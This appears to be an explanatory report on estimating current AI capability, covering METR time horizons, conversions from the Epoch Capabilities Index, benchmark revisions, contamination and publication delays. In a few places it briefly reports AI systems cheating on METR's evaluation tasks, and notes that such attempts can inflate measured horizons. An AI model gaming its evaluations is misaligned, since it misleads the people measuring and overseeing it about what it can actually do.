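An ECI score has no meaning on its own, so many readers prefer METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, fit a logistic curve to each system's successes and failures, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

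Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write the curve as

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

where h is the system's horizon, t is the human time for the task and β is the slope. This is the ECI equation with individual tasks in place of benchmarks and the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. When β is 1, it simplifies to h ÷ (h + t). A system with a two-hour horizon would then complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

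The measurable horizon has a ceiling because estimating it requires tasks long enough for the system to fail. The original suite had 170 tasks, and its long research problems were meant to take an expert about eight hours. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Suppose a suite has ten 16-hour tasks and none longer. With β at 1, a system with a 32-hour horizon would complete about 6.7 of the ten on average, and a system with a 64-hour horizon would complete 8. A twofold difference in the horizon thus depends on the results of one or two tasks, which chance could easily reverse.

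Estimates are very sensitive to what counts as success. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated attempts in which the system had cheated. Counting these attempts as successes rather than failures raises the fitted curve for long tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not settle which treatment is right.

### Converting ECI points into a time horizon

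The ECI has no fixed ceiling, so it could be used to estimate time horizons that METR can't measure, much as a bridge equation is used to estimate GDP.

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. They used about 60% of the systems that had both measures and kept the rest for testing. The line explained 85% of the variation in log horizons. Single benchmarks mostly explained less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, explained 97%, but it covered only about ten systems, and a high figure can easily arise by chance with so few.

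Epoch AI gives a simpler version: when the ECI was launched, a gain of 5 points matched roughly one doubling of the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so the conversion is

horizon = 12 hours × 2^(ECI gap ÷ 5)

A system 11.4 points above Claude Opus 4.6 would be 2.28 doublings ahead, which gives about 58 hours.

This figure is weak evidence for several reasons, starting with the conversion rate between ECI points and time horizons. The regression in the paper by Ho and colleagues implies that the horizon doubles about every 4.5 ECI points, if Claude 3.5 Sonnet is placed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. METR then changed its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). On the new tasks, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings over 23.8 ECI points, or one for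 every 4 points.

| ECI points per doubling | Basis | Horizon 11.4 points above Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Epoch's rule at launch | 58 hours |
| 4.5 | Regression by Ho and colleagues | 70 hours |
| 4 | GPT-4 and GPT-5 on METR's new suite | 86 hours |

The ECI scores add further uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 6.1 points above Claude Opus 4.6, so Epoch's rule gives it a horizon of about 28 hours. The ends of the 90% interval for its score give 20 and 45 hours, without allowing for any error in the score or horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's own range for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 to 270 hours, is too wide to narrow this down. It corresponds to 23 ECI points, about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

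Systems with the same ECI can also have different horizons, so a nowcaster who starts from only one of them could be badly wrong without knowing it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150.0, but METR's January 2026 estimates of their horizons were 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch's rule would have predicted a horizon of about 7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 when starting from GPT-5, and almost 11 when starting from Claude Opus 4.5. The actual figure was 12 hours.

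The relationship also may not be constant. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. With a fixed conversion rate, growth in both measures would have sped up by the same percentage at the same time. Both estimates are uncertain, so the mismatch does not rule out a fixed rate.

Economists check GDP nowcasts against later figures, but nobody can do the same for a 58-hour estimate until METR has tasks long enough to measure it.

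### Scores that developers choose to report

AI developers publish many of the scores in the table, and they can leave out the unflattering ones. The ECI treats blank cells as uninformative, so its estimates are subject to non-response bias if cells are blank because the scores were bad.

As a rough estimate, if chance typically moves each score by 5 percentage points and a developer reports only the half of its results that came out better than expected, the reported scores would be about 4 percentage points too high on average. For a system with an ECI near 150, this would raise the estimate by about 1 ECI point on a benchmark like ARC-AGI and 2 points on one like WeirdML. If only a quarter of the system's scores came from the developer, the bias would be about a quarter as large.

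Epoch AI accepts that developers may select favourable results, but says it also runs benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike. A bias that affected all developers equally would partly cancel out, because the ECI measures systems relative to each other. Bias would not cancel out if one developer were more selective than its rivals, or if developers had become more selective over time.

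In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a separate capability scale from 4,605 scores in Epoch's benchmark database. Of these, 26% came from developers, 34% from third-party leaderboards and 23% from Epoch's own tests, while 17% had no stated source. The developers' share was higher, at 40%, on the ten benchmarks that connect older systems to newer ones, which matter most for measuring progress over time.

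Developers can also train systems to do well on particular benchmarks, or test questions can end up in the training data. Independent testing does not fix either problem. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight systems, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates how far these systems trail the others.

Zhu looked for signs of such contamination by checking whether a benchmark had become easier for newer systems than expected from their other scores. He found this shift in six of the nine connecting benchmarks he could test. Removing the six left the ranking of systems almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but changed the distances between systems on the scale. Zhu used the scale to measure how fast AI prices were falling for a given level of quality. Under two of his three methods, removing the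 six benchmarks cut the part of the fall that came from better systems by about half.

This matters for nowcasting because a ranking is enough to identify the most capable system, but estimating how quickly capability is growing, or converting ECI points into hours, requires accurate distances between scores.

### Whether one number is enough

The ECI assumes that a single number can describe what a system can do. Ho and colleagues say that this is not strictly true and that they chose it for simplicity. The assumption fails in their own results, where Claude systems did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Gemini systems tended to show the opposite pattern. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an Epoch analysis, treats this kind of difference as a second dimension.

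In statistical tests, one dimension nevertheless explains most of the variation in scores. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variance among frontier systems, and a standard test does not support keeping a second factor. The study of Humanity's Last Exam also found one dominant factor, though its sample of 29 systems is too small to rule out slight differences between academic subjects.

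Larger data sets can detect such differences, but the differences may not be important. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) splits MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, into one ability for science and maths subjects and another for everything else. The two abilities have a correlation of 0.965. The model with two abilities still predicted about 700,000 hidden answers better than the model with one, and the difference was far too large to be chance. But the second ability raised the probability given to a typical answer by only about 0.03%.

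A dominant factor is also partly to be expected when weak systems are compared with strong ones. Among children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary, height and running speed all rise together because they increase with age, even though they are different traits. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly concludes that factor models wrongly count a system's size as a capability. Its alternative model, which treats size separately, gave a more parsimonious fit to the data.

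Researchers have extended the ECI to give each system four capabilities: solving abstract puzzles, knowing science, carrying out long tasks, and answering questions from older benchmarks. This version predicted scores left out of the fit better than a version with one capability did. But only 6% of its table was filled, and at first, repeated runs produced different sets of capabilities. To get consistent results, the researchers had to assume, among other things, that each new release in a family of systems is probably better than the last.

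That assumption resembles a transition equation, which the ECI lacks. It helps fill gaps in the data, but a nowcaster who used it could not treat an upward trend in the results as independent evidence of progress. A system with only four scores would also have four unknown capabilities, so most of its profile would come from the assumptions.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. It scores a system in a field only if the system has results from at least two benchmarks in that field. For questions such as whether a system could help with a cyberattack, the specialised index is a better starting point than the general ECI, which can be low for a highly specialised system. The general ECI is still a reasonable summary of broad progress.

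### Too few systems and too few tests

Models like the ECI have many parameters, and researchers often have few systems to estimate them from. Educational tests can have thousands of students, but *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) points out that AI evaluations have far fewer test-takers and far more questions, which usually makes an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit unstable.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses simulations to show that the uncertainty about a test question's difficulty and slope shrinks with the square root of the number of systems tested, so halving it takes four times as many systems. But adding systems hardly improves the capability estimate for any one of them, according to simulations in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026); improving that estimate takes more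 questions.

Both kinds of shortage affect the newest systems. They have taken few tests, and the hard benchmarks that could separate them have few high scores to calibrate against. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because nearly all the scores were on the flat, lower part of the curve. A single estimate can be very uncertain. For example, Epoch AI puts the ECI of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. The upper end would have made it one of the most capable systems in the world when it came out in September 2025.

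Zhu tried to fit a beta distribution to his table by maximum likelihood, but there was no best-fitting solution. When he gave each benchmark its own noise level, the estimated noise fell towards zero for benchmarks with few scores. This happens when a curve can pass almost exactly through the few points available, because the fit then keeps improving as the estimated noise shrinks. He instead used a different distribution with one noise level for all benchmarks.

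The ECI uses a beta distribution and a separate noise level for each benchmark, but its Bayesian assumptions prevent the noise from collapsing in this way. These assumptions also mean that when a benchmark has few scores, its estimated slope and noise level come largely from what is typical of other benchmarks. An unusual new benchmark may therefore get the wrong weight until more systems have been tested on it.

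## Comparing AI results when tests are corrected or replaced

AI test scores change after publication for more reasons than GDP figures do. BEA revises GDP on a timetable and mostly keeps measuring the same thing, but the organisation behind an AI benchmark can repair its tasks, change its scoring or replace it at any time. Before comparing a new system's score with an older one, a nowcaster has to check whether the test changed in between.

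### Five reasons why scores change

The table gives a case of each. In none of them did an AI system change.

| Reason | Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks repaired | Number of problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier | 50 | 43 |
| Scoring changed | Best score on ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% | 0.50% |
| Calculation changed | METR time horizons of recent systems | January 2026 values | up to 20% lower |
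| Tasks replaced | METR time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Whole index re-estimated | ECI of Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |

Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026. Its audit fixed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. When the hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 came out the following month, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* lists its score on the corrected tier as 22%. Comparing the two figures directly would suggest that the best score more than quadrupled in a month. GPT-5 may have been much better than its predecessors, or the corrections may have raised every system's score. To separate the two effects, an analyst needs the same system's score on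 both versions.

Repairing a test also raises some scores more than others. Suppose 10% of a test's reference answers are wrong, so correct solutions to those problems count as failures. A system that can solve 20% of the problems will score 18%, and one that can solve 90% will score 81%. Correcting the answers adds 2 points to the lower score and 9 to the higher one, which widens the gap from 63 points to 70 and makes progress look 11% faster.

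OpenAI found faults of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software. Its February 2026 audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, all of which AI systems often failed. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or 82 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved every problem but failed their tests would score about 84%. A higher score would not necessarily mean greater skill. The audit also found that leading systems had seen some of the problems in training, and a system that remembers the expected solution can pass a test that rejects other correct ones.

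The scoring changed for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The March 2026 version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* gave the best score as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the April revision gave it as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Both systems had come out in February. The difference is tiny next to the human score of 100%, but it matters when calculating growth from such a low starting point. A later score of 30% would be 81 times the March figure but only 60 times the April one.

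Scoring rules can affect results far more than this. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating.

### Two revisions to METR's time horizons

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the old tasks with new ones, which raised the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, to 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected its calculations, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The full 20% cut would have lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to 256 minutes, below its result on the old tasks.

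The March fix affected the level of the horizons more than their trend. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the 89-day doubling time that METR estimated in January for the period since 2024. At that rate, horizons double 8.2 times in two years. If the fix removed a third of a doubling from the newest horizon and left the oldest unchanged, the doubling time would lengthen only from 89 days to about 93.

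The new tasks had a bigger effect on the trend because they raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew 2.4-fold for the first version and 3.6-fold for the second, which adds 1.25 and 1.85 doublings to the measured progress between the same systems.

### ECI scores that change without new tests

Epoch AI estimates all ECI scores together, so a system's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Its *FAQ* describes these shifts as slight and attributes them to new systems and new benchmark results.

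They happen because new results change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark. Suppose a system's only score is 60%, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Its estimated capability is

150 + ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ 0.1 = 154.1

If results from other systems then raise the difficulty estimate to 152, the system's capability estimate rises to 156.1. With ten equally informative benchmarks, the same increase in one benchmark's difficulty would raise the capability estimate by only about 0.2 points.

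Revising one system's raw score can also change other systems' ECIs, because the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's raw score, before conversion to the ECI scale, is 0, GPT-5's is 2.0 and a newer system's is 3.0. The newer system's ECI is then 130 + 20 × (3.0 ÷ 2.0) = 160. If new data raise GPT-5's raw score to 2.1, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the newer system falls to 158.6. Gaps between systems whose raw scores did not change shrink by about 5%, so a trend of 14 points a year across those systems would become 13.3.

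The next table compares ECI scores from different dates. The first two rows marked "older table" repeat the scores used earlier to illustrate saturation.

| System | Earlier ECI | Later ECI | Dates compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 119.8 | 119.2 | Older table and 1 September 2026 |
| GPT-4 | 125.7 | 126.2 | Older table and 1 September 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | Older table and 1 September 2026 |
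| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 | 161.7 | Spring and 1 September 2026 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 151 | 1 September and 23 November 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 148 | 1 September and 23 November 2026 |

The earlier score for GPT-5.5 Pro comes from Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*, and the score may have risen partly because of new test results for that system. Most of the other changes are under a point, and the later scores for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro fall within Epoch's earlier 90% intervals. But small changes can matter when systems have similar scores. For example, the gap between GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B widened from 5.9 points to 7.0.

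The changes between September and November may reflect new data, a new statistical method or both. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven newly tracked benchmarks had been added to the index. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method, but its *Methodology* gives no date for the introduction of the current Bayesian fit. For its analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI still calculated intervals from 500 bootstrap samples, refitting the model each time on randomly resampled data, so the Bayesian fit probably came later.

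An earlier change altered what an ECI score describes. Epoch used to score each reasoning setting of a system separately, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixed the score of GPT-5 on its medium setting at 150. In March 2026, according to Aigazine, Epoch switched to one score per system, using the system's best result across settings. GPT-5 mini scored 142.0 on its medium setting in an older Epoch AI table and 145.9 in the September table. That difference combines the effects of the new definition and re-estimation, so it does not measure either effect alone.

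Re-estimation also makes it harder to tell whether progress has sped up. By 23 November the best ECI score was 173. The trend fitted to the September data had forecast 168.3 for that week, with a 90% interval of 164.7 to 174.4. The difference is almost five points, or four months of progress at the September rate. A very capable new system could explain it, but so could a re-estimated scale on which recent systems all score higher. Comparing one recent system's score in both editions would show how much the scale had moved.

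### Linking METR's old and new versions

Linking means placing scores from two versions of a test on one scale by means of systems or tasks that both versions share. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried this with METR's two sets of tasks. The work is a single-author preprint that audits the public evidence on AI progress up to 12 August 2026. Its link is a straight line between the logarithms of the horizons:

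log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon) + error

The number α changes every horizon by the same percentage, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. The slope β stretches or compresses the scale, and when it is 1, a doubling on the old version is also a doubling on the new one.

From seven systems that METR had measured on both versions, Costa estimated a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. One doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If horizons doubled every 100 days on the old version, the doubling time on the new version is

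100 ÷ 1.206 = 83 days

The ends of the interval give 98 and 72 days, so the new tasks may have barely affected the measured rate of progress or raised it by more than a third.

Someone who used the old version up to January 2026 and the new one afterwards could mistake this stretching for an acceleration. That mistake would be serious because some researchers expect a sudden acceleration if AI begins to automate AI research, and Ho and colleagues propose using their capability scale to detect one.

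The slope of 1.206 is approximate. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, so the stretching does not depend on any single system. But Costa's method treats the old horizons as exact, and random errors in them would make the estimated slope too low. The estimate could also be too high, because small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect, and a study of seven systems would detect a slope of 1.206 only 63% of the time. Costa also took METR's figures from August, so the slope probably reflects the March fix as well as the new tasks.

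The line can also be badly wrong for individual systems. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes and GPT-5 about 138, a gap of 1.07 doublings. A slope of 1.206 would widen the gap to 1.29 doublings, but in METR's January figures it shrank to 0.58. The line is reasonable for correcting a long trend, but not for converting one system's score to rank it against a close rival.

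### The choice of scale

For tests scored from 0% to 100%, the estimated slope relating scores on one test to scores on another depends on the scale used. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. On the raw percentages the slope was 1.312, which suggests that MMLU-Pro widens the gaps between systems. On the logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, the slope was 0.976, with a 95% interval of 0.793 to 1.159, which includes 1. Using logarithms of the raw percentages gave a slope of 1.984.

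The raw and logit results differ because percentages are compressed near 100%. Suppose the new test lowers every score by 1 on the logit scale. Two systems that scored 70% and 90% on the old test then score 46% and 77%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 31 but stays the same on the logit scale. The ECI's logistic curve treats scores the same way, so the logit result is more relevant to an analyst who uses the ECI.

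MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer choices and requires more demanding reasoning, so it may not measure quite the same ability. Costa therefore treats this comparison as a test of the method and does not claim that the two benchmarks are interchangeable. The same objection applies to any replacement test. A straight line can fit the scores of systems evaluated on both tests, but a newer system with an unusual mix of strengths may fall far from it.

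### How many shared systems a link needs

Costa calculated how large a departure from a slope of 1 each comparison could detect 80% of the time.

| Link | Shared systems | Smallest slope change detectable | Systems needed to detect a 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR old to new tasks | 7 | 0.252 | 31 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro, logit scale | 6 | 0.248 | 23 |

A 10% change in slope can shift a doubling time from 100 days to 91, but it would usually go undetected with only seven systems. The MMLU comparison therefore provides little evidence that the two tests have the same scale, even though its slope is close to 1.

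The numbers in the last column assume that new systems would be spread over the same range of scores as the existing ones. Their placement matters, because the standard error of a slope is roughly

size of the scatter around the line ÷ (spread of the old scores × √number of systems)

Doubling the spread of the systems' scores reduces the error in the slope as much as testing four times as many systems. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore choose some weak, some average and some strong systems. Running only the newest systems on both versions of the test would give a good estimate of the current level but a poor estimate of the slope.

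### Missing data and shared sources

When too few systems have been scored on both versions of a test, an analyst might try to compare the versions through another measure, such as the computing power used to train each system. In Costa's audit, the public data rarely allowed this. Of the 62 systems, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both.

The gaps differ between open-weight and closed systems. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Whether a value is missing therefore depends on what developers disclose and how recent the system is. A line fitted to the seven systems with complete data would be a poor guide to the newest closed systems, which nowcasters most want to know about. Costa chose the 62 systems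 for the audit and does not present them as a full list of releases, so the percentages would differ in another sample.

The audit's evidence also comes mostly from one source, with METR's new time horizons supplying 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. Costa measures this concentration by summing the squares of each source's share, which gives 0.542. Dividing 1 by this gives 1.85, so the evidence is as concentrated as if it came equally from 1.85 sources, although 16 contributed. Part of the imbalance seems to arise because Costa counted each of 26 systems twice, since METR reports horizons at success rates of both 50% and 80%. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 26 of 45 results, or 58%.

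Even 58% from one organisation is a lot, because the results share tasks, scoring rules and calculations. A single METR correction can revise them all, and their errors won't cancel out when an analyst averages them. Costa does not criticise METR here and credits its documentation with making the audit possible. A second organisation that measured time horizons over several years would help show which features of the trend come from METR's tasks and methods.

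### Are these revisions news or noise?

An analyst can apply the regression test for news and noise to METR's change of tasks. Subtracting the old log horizon from both sides of Costa's link gives

revision = α + (β − 1) × old log horizon + error

The coefficient on the old figure is 1.206 − 1, or 0.206. It would be zero if the revision were pure news and negative if it were pure noise. The revision fits neither description, because long horizons tended to rise and short ones to fall, which made the coefficient positive.

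This is probably because the two versions measure on different scales. News and noise tests assume that the first and later figures estimate the same quantity. That is broadly true of successive GDP estimates, but a new set of tasks can change the length of a "doubling". An analyst therefore has to link the versions first, then test only the differences that remain. With seven systems and two coefficients to estimate, very little information is left for that test.

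Other AI revisions fit the two categories only loosely. Repairing a wrong reference answer removes measurement error, as a noise revision does, but such errors nearly always lower scores, whereas the standard noise model assumes errors that average zero. Re-estimating ECI uses results that did not exist earlier, so it is more like a news revision. The six changes in the table above go in both directions, as news revisions should, but six changes to jointly estimated scores can't establish a pattern.

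The record of AI corrections is much shorter than it looks. When METR changes its tasks, every time horizon changes, but an analyst has seen only one change of tasks. Mankiw and Shapiro had 28 quarters of GNP revisions and still warned that their tests had limited power. Costa's audit lists only 20 events other than releases and benchmark results, and these include contamination findings and field experiments as well as corrections. The corrections also come from different benchmarks, which are run in different ways. BEA's past revisions help predict its future ones because it follows similar procedures each time, but a correction to FrontierMath is little help in predicting METR's next revision.

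For now, adjusting a new AI score by the average size of past corrections would be unsound. A nowcaster can adjust a score when an audit has found a specific fault, much as economists could allow for the 911,000 overcounted jobs once BLS had announced them. Otherwise, the possibility of a correction is a reason to widen the margin of error.

### Keeping AI results comparable

The most basic precaution is to store a dated copy of every table used in a nowcast. Without one, nobody can later tell whether an estimate changed because a new system was added or because an old score was revised. Epoch AI offers a download of the exact data behind its September 2026 trend, and its *Overview* links to the public code for the index. Costa kept a local copy of METR's horizons.

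Each stored score needs a label identifying the test version. One of Epoch's older tables, for example, identifies the FrontierMath problem set by its date, 28 February 2025, and each system by its reasoning setting. Costa recommends also recording the prompts, tools, computing budget and method of judging answers, since any of these can change a score.

An index score reported without its version number can mislead within days. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index on 3 September 2026. Four days later, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 of the index, on which Astra scored 53. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. If that gap refers to version 4.3, Sol scored 47, and comparing that with Astra's older score of 57 would give a gap of 10 points.

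When a test changes, its maintainers should run a group of older systems on both versions. Costa suggests keeping a permanent panel of open-weight systems for this purpose. Anyone can keep a copy of these systems and retest it years later, whereas a developer can withdraw or alter a closed system. Costa's sample of METR's data includes no open-weight systems, a gap the panel would also help fill. The panel would still need some closed systems, because open-weight ones usually trail the frontier and so can't be used to check how the new version works at the top of the scale.

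If no such group exists, it is safest to keep the two versions as separate series and calculate growth only within each, as with a reworded survey question. A single shared system is not enough to join them. Suppose an analyst adjusts the old METR series to match the new one at one system and assumes a slope of 1, when the true slope is 1.206. If another system's horizon is three doublings longer than the shared system's on the old version, its adjusted horizon would be 0.62 doublings too low. A correct horizon of 10 hours on the new version would appear as about 6.5 hours in the joined series.

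## Allowing for the delay before AI results are published

A test score describes an AI system on the day of the test. By the time readers see the score, developers may have released a better one. A nowcaster has to work out how old the evidence is and how much the best systems have probably improved since.

### Four stages of delay

A new system's results become public in four stages:

- from the end of training to internal use, while the developer prepares the system for its own staff;
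- from internal use to release, while staff work with a system that outsiders can't try;
- from release to test, while evaluators get access and set up their tools;
- from test to publication, while they check the results.

Developers seldom disclose enough dates to follow one system through all four stages, so the table combines dates from several 2026 systems. Model 2 is the codename of an internal Anthropic system, and its dates come from The Indian Express. The publication dates for the other three come from METR's online tracker.

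| System | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | End of training, July | Still unreleased on 5 November | More than 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Release, February | METR's result, 20 February | Less than 3 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Release, February | METR's result, 15 April | About 2 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR's test, March | METR's result, 8 May | 5 to 10 weeks |

The stages don't always come in this order. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary on 26 June, so readers had a result before they could use the system. This required OpenAI's cooperation. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary.

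METR has each system attempt every task six times, about 1,000 attempts in all, which should take roughly a day. But equipment fails, some tasks need repairs, and reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating, so an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR also has limited staff and skips some systems. In early September 2026 its tracker had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR had added nothing since 8 May. The highest time horizon on the tracker may therefore belong to a system that others have already overtaken.

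### How far academic papers trail the frontier

Academic papers take longer than METR's posts. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how outdated the systems in them are. They searched a database of publications for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. An AI system then picked out 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. For each paper, they calculated

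gap = ECI of the best public system on the test date − ECI of the best system in the paper

The median gap was 10.45 ECI points across the 12,668 papers with enough data, and it grew by about 4 points a year.

The test dates are the weak point, because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could analyse give one. For the others, the researchers assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that give a test date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

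The frontier has recently advanced by roughly 15 ECI points a year, and at that pace the two gaps equal about eight months and three months. The exact pace matters little for recent papers. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and using that rate would shorten the longer delay by less than a month. But the frontier moved at only about half its current speed before April 2024, so a 10-point gap in a paper from that period represents well over a year.

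The assumed dates could explain much of the difference between 10.45 and 3.52. If researchers ran their tests a year before publication, the 180-day rule compares their models with a frontier that is six months too recent, which adds about 7 points. But researchers who record their test dates may also take more care to use current models, in which case 3.52 is too low for papers in general. Vague model names also inflate the larger figure. When researchers named their model only as "ChatGPT", Gringras and Salahshoor treated it as a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. Choosing the version by the paper's date lowered the median gap to 9.01.

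Some of the gap comes from researchers' choices rather than delay. They may test a cheap model when a stronger one from the same family is available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. They may also fail to report settings that affect the result. Among papers with full text that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% report whether it was on. Adding eight months of progress to a paper's score would not correct for either problem.

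The gap also excludes the delay between testing and publication. In April 2026, the average paper's best model was 22.46 points below that month's frontier, compared with 7.64 points in April 2023. At 15 points a year, 22.46 points is about 18 months of progress.

These delays matter because an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. A doctor who reads that "AI" failed at a diagnosis may be reading about a model that nobody would now choose. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they cannot say how often a current model would succeed.

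### Carrying an old reading forward

If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, a nowcaster can update an old reading with

horizon now = old horizon × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours, it would grow over a six-month delay to about 45 hours if it doubles every four months, or about 67 hours if it doubles every 89 days. The table repeats the calculation for the two ends of METR's interval, 8.5 and 55 hours.

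| Horizon at the time of the test | After six months, doubling every 4 months | After six months, doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 24 hours | 35 hours |
| 16 hours | 45 hours | 67 hours |
| 55 hours | 156 hours | 229 hours |

Changing the doubling time changes the answer by a factor of 1.5, while moving from one end of METR's interval to the other changes it by a factor of 6.5. It would take almost two and a half years for the estimates from the two doubling times to differ by that much. For delays of a few months, a better measurement of the starting point would therefore improve the answer more than a better estimate of the trend. The starting point is especially poorly measured here because 16 hours is also the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure.

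Counting from 8 May, when the result was published, instead of from the test in March would leave out five to ten weeks of progress. At a four-month doubling time, that would make the nowcast roughly 20% to 30% too low.

A steady doubling time may be a poor assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier systems passed through this easier range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, which had one of 214 minutes. A doubling time estimated over a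 period that includes those years may be too short for today's systems.

### Progress in steps

The public frontier rises only when a developer releases a better system. Suppose a new best system comes out every four months with twice the horizon of the last one. A smooth trend drawn through the release dates is correct on those dates, but by the day before the next release it shows almost twice the horizon of any available system. Averaged over all days, the trend would be about 40% too high.

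Actual releases are less regular. Extending GPT-5's 214 minutes from August 2025 at a four-month doubling time gives 6.6 hours for late November and 10 hours for early February. METR's figures were 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February, so the projection was too high for the first and too low for the second. The comparison is rough because the figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate METR's March correction.

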